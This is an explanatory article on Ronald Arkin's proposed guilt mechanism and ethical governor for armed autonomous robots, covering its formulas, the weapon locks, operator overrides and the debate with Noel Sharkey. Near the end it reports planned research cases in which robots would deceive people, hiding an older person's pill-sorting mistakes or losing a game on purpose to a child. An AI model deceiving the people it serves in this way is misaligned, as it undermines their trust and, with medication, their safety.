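# Artificial conscience in robots: the case for and against an internal guilt or reflection mechanism

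## What is meant by a conscience in a robot

An artificial conscience is software that judges a machine's own actions against norms, before or after the act, and changes the machine's behaviour accordingly. Most of the debate about it concerns armed robots. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed such software to the US Army in 2006 and spent three years designing and simulating it. He argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, replies that words like "conscience" and "guilt" imply abilities the software lacks. He has called for an international ban on robots that choose and attack targets by themselves.

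*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a test case in which a simulated unmanned helicopter, armed with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy fighters. In the first zone, its software estimates that bombing an enemy unit will kill no civilians and cause no excessive damage to civilian buildings, and it drops the bomb. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the helicopter's sensors detect a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The problem is what should happen inside the helicopter before it reaches the second zone.

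Without any special provision, the helicopter would fly on with the same bombs and the same way of estimating harm. In Arkin's design, the software raises a stored number, the guilt variable, by an amount that depends on the harm. The new total passes the limit the designers set for the bombs, so the software locks them for the rest of the mission. In the second zone, the helicopter has to use its missiles. More noncombatants die, the variable reaches its maximum, and the software shuts off every weapon. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until an operator overrides the lock or people review the mission after its return.

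### Three mechanisms under one name

The word "conscience" covers three mechanisms in this debate, and they act at different times.

A conscience can be a check made before an attack. Arkin's version is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the weapons and the control software that proposes attacks. The governor compares each proposed attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. A single matching prohibition blocks the attack. If none matches, the governor still requires a positive obligation to attack, and it searches for the weapon and firing position that will do the least harm to civilians. In another simulation by Arkin and colleagues, loosely modelled on a real event, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside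 a zone where attacks are permitted. The control software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, which the laws of war protect. The governor also reports the reason to the human commander.

A conscience can be a guilt response that follows an attack. The ethical adaptor, the component that locked the helicopter's weapons, produces this response. It compares the damage that the robot and its human colleagues find with the damage the software had estimated, and it also uses criticism from operators. It only reduces the weapons still available to the robot and does not affect whether a particular target is judged lawful.

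After a mission, a conscience can take the form of reflection, a review of what caused the violations and which rules should change. For the helicopter, that would mean finding out why the estimate missed two people and perhaps adding a prohibition for later missions. Arkin and colleagues included this review in their design but had not built it. The omission matters because the guilt response makes the robot less destructive but does not make its next estimate more accurate, which would require something like this review.

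The dispute is mostly about the guilt response. A check that blocks forbidden attacks resembles an ordinary safety interlock, and the main question about it is whether it would work. A guilt response raises further questions, including whether the name fits and whether the name does harm. Guilt was a late addition to the project, the last of the six stages of work listed in Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). The report used the phrase "artificial conscience" for software that limits a robot's actions, and put the word "conscience" in quotation marks. Arkin was also more modest about the phrase than his critics sometimes allow. In an interview for the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he spoke of the "so-called" artificial conscience and described it as just a mechanism for making the system comply with the laws of war.

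### The legal terms

Four terms from law and weapons policy recur throughout the argument.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly what it will hit. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) describes one example, the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if the database does not list it as friendly.

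The Harpy also illustrates *distinction*, the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats this as the first rule of the law on attacks. A radar on an anti-aircraft station is a military target, but Sharkey points out that the Harpy cannot tell it from a radar on the roof of a school.

*Proportionality* limits the civilian harm that an attack on a lawful target may cause. The customary rule, as worded in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Sharkey gives the example of a strike near a school with 200 children in it. Software might find a bomb that would kill fifty of them instead of all, but the rule still requires someone to decide whether attacking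 the target justifies killing fifty children, or any.

*Military necessity* has a legal meaning and a narrower technical one. Diakonia's *Basic principles of IHL* presents humanitarian law as a compromise between military necessity, meaning what an army needs to do in order to fight, and people's need for protection. In Arkin's software, military necessity is a setting that records how important a target or mission is. A drone hunting small groups of soldiers in an area with no high-priority targets runs on a low setting and may attack only if it can keep civilian harm very small. A higher setting permits more harm and slows the growth of the guilt variable, so the same unexpected deaths raise it less on an important mission.

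These rules explain why Arkin wanted something besides the governor. Proportionality concerns the harm that an attacker expects, and the helicopter's software had predicted none. The attack passed the proportionality check, and the two deaths do not by themselves make it unlawful. Arkin and colleagues reserve guilt for cases like this, in which the harm was unintended. Unlike a legal judgment, the guilt variable records that the machine's model of the world was wrong and that people died as a result.

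### Guilt and shame

Arkin took his idea of guilt from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003) sorts moral emotions into four families. Contempt, anger and disgust condemn other people. Shame, embarrassment and guilt are about oneself. Compassion responds to the suffering of others. Gratitude and elevation (the uplift people feel at someone else's goodness) respond to good deeds.

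Haidt distinguishes between guilt and shame, which people confuse in ordinary speech. A person feels guilt when they judge that they did something bad, and shame when they judge that they themselves are defective. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose may feel guilt and think "I misread that label", or feel shame and think "I am not fit to be a nurse". Guilt tends to lead people to confess, apologise and help the person they harmed, whereas shame tends to lead them to hide or withdraw.

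Arkin and colleagues chose guilt because it is a judgement against a specific behaviour, which gives the agent a chance to act differently. Later work lends this some support. According to *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept*, guilt is more likely than shame to change behaviour, presumably because an act is easier to change than a whole character. Arkin was also drawn to compassion, but he and his colleagues found too few models of it that they could turn into software. They argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion, since those laws protect civilians and the wounded. In a later paper, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children and old people.

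Human guilt may not carry over fully to a robot. Haidt reports that guilt arises mainly in close relationships and works by repairing them. The helicopter has no relationship with the people it killed, and it does nothing for their families. The guilt variable also loses the specificity that made guilt seem a good model, because it is a single running total that disarms the whole machine at its maximum. That final state looks more like the withdrawal that goes with shame. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* reviews newer findings that shame, too, can lead people to make amends. A weapons lock can still be useful, but these points weaken any argument that a guilt variable would have good effects in a robot simply because guilt has good effects in people.

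In a footnote, Arkin and colleagues explain that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable. They add that the robot has no inner sense of guilt such as a person might have.

### The Army project and the "guilty robots"

The project began when Arkin, who was sitting on a panel that advised the US Army on its robotics research, raised the subject of robot ethics. "I wasn't laughed out of the room," he later told Paul Hyman of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The Army encouraged him to submit a proposal, and in 2006 he sent one to the Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. This was far less than any of his earlier defence grants, and Arkin suspected that it reflected the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

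In its first year, the project surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Of the respondents, 56% rejected the idea of an autonomous robot taking human life. Fifty-nine percent thought that sympathy would benefit a military robot and 49% thought that guilt would, while 75% opposed anger. These figures call for some caution because the survey ran online and Arkin described the typical respondent as a Western man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots.

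Arkin designed the software in the second year. In the third, he and his students built prototypes and ran them in a simulator, without real weapons. Besides the governor and the adaptor, they built a "responsibility advisor", which explains to the operator why the robot will not fire and requires two people to sign to override the refusal. Arkin published the full account in May 2009 as a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. On whether the Defense Department would ever use the design, he told Hyman that you hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback".

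The press was more enthusiastic. In November 2008 the New York Times quoted Arkin's hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". In December 2009 the New York Times Magazine included "Guilty Robots" in its annual list of ideas. Dara Kerr's entry, which Wallach and Allen (2009) reproduced on their machine ethics blog in *Guilty Robots make it into the NYT Magazine's Year in Ideas*, said that the machines would have "something akin to emotions" and might refuse to fight altogether. The possible refusal to fight is a fair description of the weapons lock, but the claim about emotions is hard to reconcile with Arkin's footnote. While the work was still under way, Arkin had said in the Fondazione Bassetti interview that it was getting perhaps more attention than it deserved.

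### Where Arkin and Sharkey part

Arkin and Sharkey agree on more than the publicity suggests. Both accept that soldiers sometimes commit crimes, and Sharkey calls Arkin's wish to prevent these crimes well meaning. Neither thinks a robot can be blamed for a killing.

Arkin and Sharkey disagree first about what machines will be able to perceive. The design depends on sensors and software that can tell a fighter from a civilian and count the dead afterwards. Arkin and colleagues concede that existing technology could not discriminate targets accurately in most situations, but they expect robots to surpass people at it because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points. Sharkey sees no evidence for that expectation and doubts that machines will ever match a soldier's judgment.

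Arkin and Sharkey also disagree about the guilt variable. Arkin holds that a robot that stops using its weapons after unexpected deaths is better than one that does not, and that guilt is a sensible model for the mechanism. Sharkey regards the mechanism as a cut-off switch and considers it misleading to call it guilt.

Arkin wants the software to stop the robot from acting until a named person has accepted responsibility. Sharkey thinks it will still be impossible to trace responsibility to any one of the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officials who chose to deploy the machine.

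Arkin and Sharkey disagree most about how talk of a robot conscience affects decisions about weapons. Arkin thinks autonomous weapons are almost inevitable, and that building safeguards into them is therefore urgent. Sharkey fears that lawmakers and generals who hear about guilt and compassion in robots will believe a technical fix is near and put off the ban he thinks they should adopt now. The question remains practical, since the ICRC was still calling on states to establish binding rules in 2026.

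## How the proposed guilt mechanism works

The guilt variable rises when an attack does more harm than the software predicted. The ethical governor makes the prediction before the attack, and the ethical adaptor compares it with the actual damage afterwards.

### The check before an attack

Arkin and colleagues describe a governor that first turns sensor data, mission orders and the proposed attack into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". Every time the control software proposes an attack, the governor recomputes these statements and checks them against a stored set of rules.

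Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Arkin, in *What's Next Indeed!*, a set of slides from 2010, reduces the test to a single line of logic, which in words reads:

permission to fire ⇔ (the attack breaks no prohibition) AND (at least one obligation requires it)

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan connect the second condition to responsibility. The operator must read and accept every obligation before the mission, so each attack can be traced to an order that a particular person approved.

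The simulated funeral shows how the test works. Arkin's group based the scenario on an Associated Press report from September 2006 about the military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone's control software attacks any enemy it has identified, so only the governor can restrain it. When the drone finds the mourners, the governor records that it has identified the target with enough confidence, that the target is inside the permitted zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The rule protecting cultural property forbids an attack when "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark" is true. Both conditions are met, so the governor blocks the attack before checking whether the orders require one or how many civilians would die. The target's importance doesn't affect the decision because the rule has no term for it.

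In another simulated mission, no prohibition rules out the attack entirely. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Its orders oblige it to attack convoys. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and tries one release position after another. It rejects positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so many deaths. Eventually it finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack. If every position had failed, the governor would have tried a less destructive weapon, and if no weapon had worked, it would have blocked the attack.

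The governor limits collateral damage according to a table that grades targets from 1 to 5 by military necessity. The prototype permitted no collateral damage for targets at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The designers invented these limits for the demonstration.

In the taxi case, the governor predicts the deaths and classes them as acceptable in advance, so the adaptor's damage check detects nothing wrong if the prediction is correct.

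### What sets off the guilt response

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) introduced the prototype that uses guilt to change what a robot does next. Guilt rises after operators or other friendly personnel criticize the robot, or after the robot makes its own damage assessment.

That assessment starts automatically each time the robot uses lethal force. The robot combines its sensor data with reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence, and estimates three kinds of damage: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. For each kind of damage, Arkin and colleagues give the same condition:

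guilt accrues if d − d̂ > t

Here d is the damage the robot finds, d̂ (read "d-hat") is the damage the governor estimated before the attack, and t is a tolerance the designers choose. If t is zero for noncombatant casualties, a single death beyond the estimate adds guilt. If t is 2 and the governor predicted no deaths, guilt accrues only from the third death. In the convoy example, the governor predicted one death and one occurred, so with a tolerance of zero no guilt accrues, but a second death would add some.

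This condition determines only whether guilt should rise. To calculate how much it should rise, the designers drew on psychology.

### A questionnaire about human guilt

Few existing models suited the purpose. One concerned how people divide work. Another described guilt in situations involving prejudice, where a person who has done wrong first wants less contact with the offended party, then more once there is a chance to repair the harm. Arkin and colleagues chose a third model, by the Leuven psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck.

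Smits (2003) explains where that model came from in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*. Forty-six high-school students described situations in which they had felt guilty, and the researchers selected ten, including copying someone's homework, hurting a friend in a discussion and having a borrowed jacket stolen. Another 268 students imagined themselves in each situation and answered whether they would feel that they had violated a norm, worry about what they had done, want to make up for it, and feel guilty.

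The model explains the answers by comparing a situation with a person. Each situation j has a guilt-inducing power, β, and each person i has a guilt threshold, θ. When the power exceeds the threshold, the person is more likely than not to feel guilty. The equation is:

logit(Pᵢⱼ) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

P is the probability that the person feels guilty in that situation. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when the probability is one half, positive above that and negative below it. The weight a measures how sharply a situation separates guilt-prone people from others.

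Two of the students' situations illustrate the equation. Failing to prevent an accident at a youth group had a power of 0.412 and copying homework had a power of −0.821, both with a weight of 3. For a student with a threshold of zero, the equation gives a 77% chance of feeling guilty about the accident and an 8% chance for the homework. For a less guilt-prone student with a threshold of 1, the chance of guilt about the accident falls to 15%.

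A second equation breaks down the power of a situation into components:

βⱼ = σ₁βⱼ₁ + σ₂βⱼ₂ + σ₃βⱼ₃ + τ

Each component describes how strongly the situation provokes one of the other reactions in the questionnaire, σ is the weight of that reaction, and τ is a constant that adjusts the scale. Worrying about the act had the largest weight, at 0.591. The wish to make amends had a weight of 0.300 and the sense of having violated a norm 0.245, while τ was −0.082. The guilt-inducing powers reconstructed from these components had a correlation of 0.99 with those estimated directly from the guilt answers.

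Smits started with two more candidates, responsibility and negative self-evaluation, but the final model omits both. Judges agreed so closely about who was responsible in each story that responsibility seemed to belong to the situation rather than to the person's reaction. Negative self-evaluation was almost indistinguishable from norm violation, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten situations.

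### From a probability to a quantity

Arkin and Ulam did not need to predict whether a robot would feel guilty. They wanted a number that they could add to a running total, so they dropped the logit and used the right-hand side of the equation as the amount of guilt:

Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

The symbols stayed the same, but most of them acquired new meanings.

| Symbol | In the model of people | In the robot |
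|---|---|---|
| a | How sharply a situation separates guilt-prone people from others | A factor from 0 to 1, lower for more important missions |
| β | The guilt-inducing power of a situation | A weighted sum of the damage from an attack |
| θ | A person's guilt threshold | A threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission |
| σ | The weight of a reaction, estimated from the questionnaire | The weight of a kind of damage, chosen by the designer |
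| τ | A constant that adjusts the scale | An amount derived from the operator's input |

In the robot, β has four components instead of three. The demonstration gave them these weights:

- friendly casualties, with an infinite weight
- noncombatant casualties, with a weight of 1
- noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, with a weight of 50
- structural damage to civilian property beyond what the target's military necessity allowed, with a weight of 25

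The robot's formula has the same structure as the psychological model but little of its content. The students' components were reactions to having done something, while the robot's are measures of damage. Worry, which mattered most to the students, has no counterpart in the robot. The two components that measure harm beyond an allowed level correspond loosely to norm violation, and the weapons lock replaces the wish to make amends. The questionnaire is reasonable evidence about when Belgian teenagers say they would feel guilty, but not about how guilt changes what people do later. It therefore does not support the particular weights or the lock.

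Arkin and colleagues write that they chose the model partly because it had a guilt threshold like the one in their own design. But the student's threshold affects whether a situation provokes guilt at all, while the robot's threshold determines what happens after guilt has built up over several attacks.

Dropping the logit also creates a small mathematical problem. In the original equation, a negative result simply means a probability below one half. In the robot's formula, it would reduce the running total of guilt, which the design does not allow. The formula therefore needs either a threshold below the lowest possible value of β or an extra rule that treats negative results as zero.

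### How guilt restricts the weapons

The adaptor adds each new amount to a stored total, V_guilt. Unless an operator overrides it, the total cannot fall during a mission, even after repeated accurate attacks with no civilian casualties.

The designers sort the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and give each class its own guilt limit. The most destructive class has the lowest limit, so it is the first that the robot loses. When the total exceeds a class's limit, the adaptor deactivates every weapon in that class for the rest of the mission. Above all these limits is a maximum for the whole robot, which Arkin and colleagues express as a rule:

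IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions that the robot may take, and ∅ is the empty set. Once the total passes the maximum, the robot may take no lethal action, whatever the target. The software cannot lift this restriction while the robot is in the field, even if the total were somehow to fall.

The governor's prototype used invented weapon data that illustrate the effect of locking a weapon. Against a small convoy, a 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance of success and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet, and a chain gun had a 2% chance and a radius of one foot. Losing the bombs would therefore greatly shrink the area of danger but leave the robot much less able to destroy its target.

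The best feature of the design is that errors in its numbers cannot make more force available to the robot. Nobody knows the right weight for a damaged building or the right limit for a bomb. A poor choice may lock a weapon too early or too late, but the adaptor cannot unlock a weapon or give the robot a more powerful one. Arkin and colleagues likewise describe the system as becoming steadily less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or inaccurate.

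### The helicopter's guilt, calculated

The helicopter mission described earlier supplies the one fully worked calculation. The first bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building, where the governor had predicted no harm to either. No friendly soldiers died. The adaptor treated the harm to people and the harm to property each as "an underestimate of a single magnitude", meaning that the real damage was one level worse than the forecast. The mission had medium military necessity, for which the factor a was 0.75. Leaving aside friendly casualties for the moment, the calculation was:

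0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The maximum was 100. The total of 57.75 was above the bombs' limit and below the missiles' limit, so the adaptor locked only the bombs.

The demonstration also set the factor at 1 for low military necessity and 0.5 for high, which gives these totals for the same damage.

| Military necessity | Factor a | Guilt after the first strike | Further guilt needed to reach 100 | Total after an identical second strike |
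|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 23 | 154 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 42.25 | 115.5 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 77 |

A second strike with the same results would disarm the robot on a mission of low or medium military necessity, but on a high-necessity mission it would take a third. Arkin and colleagues intended this effect, and they describe the high setting as one that allows "significant amounts of collateral damage" without much guilt.

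In the simulation, the second strike killed more noncombatants and raised the total to its maximum, so it must have added at least 42.25. If it damaged no buildings and the deaths were again one level worse than forecast, six deaths would have added 0.75 × (6 + 50) = 42, for a total of 99.75, and the remaining weapons would have stayed available. A seventh death would have brought the total to 100.5 and disarmed the helicopter. In both cases, most of the guilt comes from the forecast error rather than the number of people killed.

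The first calculation also depended on ground forces being nearby, because they, not the helicopter, found the two bodies. Without their report, the adaptor would have counted only the damaged building, and the total would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75.

### Loose ends in the formula

The published calculation leaves out θ, the robot's guilt threshold, which the general formula subtracts from β. The result is the same as if the threshold were zero. A threshold of 10, for instance, would have reduced the first strike's guilt from 57.75 to 50.25. The calculation also includes no value for τ, presumably because no operator had criticised the robot.

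Friendly casualties cause a more awkward problem. Their weight is infinite so that a single friendly death takes guilt straight to the maximum. But nobody on the friendly side died, so the published sum begins with zero multiplied by infinity, which has no defined value. Arkin and colleagues evidently count it as zero. If a program followed the formula literally, standard computer arithmetic would make the product a special value called "not a number", and the sum would become "not a number" as well. Any test of whether that value is greater than a limit comes out false, so the adaptor would not lock anything. A separate rule could easily fix this by setting guilt to the maximum after any friendly death and leaving the term out of the sum otherwise.

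The components with weights of 50 and 25 are harder to interpret. The first is defined as the number of noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allowed. In the example, two people died where the forecast was zero, but the value is 1 because the adaptor counts levels of error, not people. Counting people would give 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, which would almost disarm the helicopter after one strike.

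The definition also refers to the harm that military necessity allowed, but the example uses the harm that the governor predicted, which can be very different. In the governor's table, a target in the middle of the scale may justify low or even medium collateral damage, and the helicopter's first strike caused low levels of both kinds. If the adaptor counted only harm above that allowance, both components would be zero, and the strike would add 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The same attack could therefore produce 1.5, 57.75 or 95.25 points of guilt, depending on how a programmer reads the definition. This matters little in a demonstration, but in a real weapon it would determine whether the lock ever operated.

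A smaller discrepancy concerns the final limit. The formal rule disarms the robot when guilt exceeds the maximum of 100, but in the description of the simulation, the weapons shut off when guilt reaches the maximum. The two versions differ only when guilt is exactly 100.

### The operator's override

In Arkin's design, a human operator can override the software governor's decision, permitting an attack it has blocked or blocking one it has permitted. In logic, this is an "exclusive or" between the operator's signal and the governor's decision.

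The formula treats stopping an attack and permitting a blocked one alike, but the procedure for permitting one is stricter. In Arkin and colleagues' design, a single operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, as with an emergency stop. Permitting a blocked attack requires separate coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The responsibility advisor first displays each prohibition the attack would break, and the operator must acknowledge them one by one. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for notifying military lawyers and international authorities. After an override, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the people who ordered the override accept full responsibility for what the robot does.

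They did not generally recommend this feature and thought it might be wise to omit it, so that the system could err only by failing to fire. They allowed it because of the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that a commander facing imminent catastrophe may have to override the laws of war and must then bear the guilt. On this view, a human can make that choice but the robot never should.

An operator can also lift a guilt lock, provided that he or she explicitly takes responsibility and accepts an external review afterwards. The software cannot lift the lock itself. A commander who badly needs the bombs can therefore still use them, but the adaptor makes this slower and leaves a record.

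The operator also uses the responsibility advisor before the mission. The operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of the last training course, then chooses a mission. The advisor presents each obligation in plain language with related cases from the news, then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts responsibility by typing his or her name.

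Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor when they described it. In their feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user. One mission recreated the funeral, and the other recreated footage in which an Apache helicopter crew shoots three insurgents, wounds one of them and then receives an order to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules for both missions. Experiments were still under way to test whether such advice makes operators more likely to obey the laws of war.

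### What the group built and what it left for later

In September 2009, Arkin told the Army that his group had completed all the project's goals. That claim is fair if the goal was a working demonstration, since the governor could block a simulated attack and the adaptor could calculate guilt and lock simulated weapons. Arkin and colleagues describe the adaptor as a proof of concept and warn that its weights and limits are arbitrary placeholders. They suggest that designers might find better values through simulation, or through a form of machine learning that nobody had yet developed for the purpose.

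A simulation with invented casualties can show that the software locks a weapon when its rules require it, but not that a robot with an adaptor would kill fewer civilians than one without. That would depend on how often real forecasts are wrong, how reliably the robot learns of deaths, and what its operators do when its best weapons are locked.

The main missing part was after-action reflection. In the helicopter's case, it might have revealed that the software had overlooked people inside buildings, and added a rule against bombing near occupied houses. In his slides, Arkin also wanted the adaptor to pass on what one robot had learned to all similar robots, so that a mistake by one helicopter would change the behaviour of the whole fleet.

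Arkin and colleagues would limit this learning by letting the adaptor change the rules only between missions, and the software would have to explain each change to the operator before the next mission. They wanted people to be able to read and correct every rule. This was their answer to the worry that nobody can fairly take responsibility for a machine whose behaviour keeps changing. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the review harder to build, because the software would have to find the cause of an error and turn it into a rule that a soldier could understand.

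### Later work on moral emotions

Arkin's next uses for the guilt formula were outside the military. A decade after the first adaptor, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year project on human-robot interaction, funded by the US National Science Foundation. The researchers planned to use the humanoid robots Pepper, Nao and Milo.

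The new project kept the equation and replaced the emotion:

Empathyᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

In this version, β is the power of a situation to call for empathy, and a depends on how necessary an empathic response is. The result helps the robot choose between three ethical theories that recommend different actions, but does not lock anything. Utilitarianism favours the action with the best overall consequences. Kant's ethics holds that some duties, such as the duty not to lie, apply whatever the consequences. The philosopher W. D. Ross's theory holds that people have several duties and that the more important duty should prevail when they conflict.

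In one planned test case, a robot playing a game with a child could lose on purpose if the child seemed upset. In another, a robot helping an older person practise sorting pills could hide some mistakes to reduce frustration, though at some risk to safety. According to the project description at Penn State, the decision to deceive would depend partly on whether the person felt shame, embarrassment, guilt or empathy. Arkin and colleagues now wanted to reduce the guilt, shame and frustration that people might feel around a robot, whereas guilt in the helicopter was a variable that represented the robot's own errors.

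Arkin's later publications do not appear to report a working version of after-action reflection. The 2019 plans include a related research question, whether a robot's ethical performance improves with experience. The researchers intended to judge improvement by comparing the robot's choices with those of ethics experts and ordinary people, not by tracing a civilian's death back to the faulty estimate that caused it.

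## The case for giving a robot a guilt mechanism

Arkin's case for the guilt mechanism starts from a comparison between robots and soldiers. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war, only better than people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers sometimes break the laws of war, even after training.
2. Many of these violations come from fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and a robot needs none of these.
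3. A robot with good enough sensors and software could therefore break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.
4. Such a robot would still make mistakes, and some of them would kill civilians.
5. After a mistake like that, a robot that can lay down its arms is better than one that cannot.

The first three claims support building armed robots, and the other two support giving them a guilt mechanism. Someone who opposes all armed robots could still agree that any robot already in the field should stop firing after it kills people whose deaths it had not predicted.

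### What a robot can leave out

Arkin's first reason for thinking that robots could do better than soldiers is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed takes a risk by waiting, whereas a robot can wait because a commander can accept losing it. Arkin also mentions "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. It may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thinks robots need not share this weakness, although badly designed software can also underweight evidence against its first classification of a target.

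Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes goes beyond fear and anger. It includes revenge after heavy losses, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing, but also weak leadership, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot free of the personal causes could still receive an unclear order. A commander under pressure for results could also overstate the military necessity of the robot's targets, which would loosen the limits on civilian harm. The comparison with soldiers is therefore weaker for crimes that begin further up the chain of command than for those that begin with the person holding the weapon.

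### Why the robot should disarm

In an interview with Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said he wants guilt to make a robot less likely to use a weapon again "under similar circumstances" after an attack does much more damage than the robot had properly estimated. If the errors continue, he wants the robot to stop engaging targets at all. Arkin calls the unexpected damage bad "moral luck", a philosopher's term for cases in which the moral standing of an act depends on things the agent did not control.

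This aim is modest and fairly persuasive. The robot has just received evidence that its picture of the world is wrong, and nobody can repair its software during a mission, so it is reasonable for the robot to hold fire when it cannot diagnose the fault.

One bad result, however, is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose that even with the best possible forecasts, each strike has a 5% chance of doing more harm than predicted. The chance of at least one such result in twenty strikes is about 64%. Because the guilt variable cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes, even a robot with excellent forecasts would eventually lose the use of its weapons if it fired often enough. Arkin would probably accept this, since the robot errs toward not firing. But disarming the robot puts people at risk when it is protecting someone, or when the troops who take over its task are more dangerous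 to civilians than it was.

### The 2006 survey in Iraq

Arkin relies heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq to show that soldiers could behave better. According to the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), the team worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, assessing the troops' mental health and the care available to them. For the first time, it also asked about battlefield ethics. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

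About 10% of the troops reported that they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged their property without need. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Arkin also lists these results:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
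| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. Violations were also more common among troops who had lost a member of their team.

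These figures are troubling, but they don't measure the kind of wrong an armed robot might do. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains that "mistreating" meant stealing from a noncombatant, destroying or damaging property without need, or hitting or kicking someone, none of which is a killing. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report the soldiers' answers to each item: 37% had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces, 13% had needlessly damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. An armed drone would do none of these things in anger, but the survey gives no rate of unlawful killing by soldiers to compare with the drone's.

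The exact percentages are also uncertain. In Arkin's list, 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person, which leaves 55% who would. Warner and colleagues put the share who would report at 44% in the same survey. The lower figure strengthens Arkin's point, if anything, but the 11-point gap is a reason not to rely on any single number.

Answers about attitudes need even more careful interpretation. The Mental Health Advisory Team (2008), in its report on the following year's survey, noted that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that the direct link between attitudes and behaviour is quite weak. A soldier who says on a questionnaire that torture is acceptable may never mistreat anyone. Major General Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, went further and told reporters that the troops were not acting on such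 thoughts. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of them who reported mistreating people or damaging property.

### Anger, combat and training

The evidence on what causes misconduct gives Arkin's comparison some support, because a robot can be ambushed without wanting to hurt anyone in return. In the 2007 survey, the team found that reports of misconduct rose with time in Iraq because soldiers accumulated combat experience. Nine kinds of experience could each account for the link between time deployed and insulting noncombatants, including being ambushed, seeing dead or badly wounded Americans, and being in danger while the rules of engagement prevented a response.

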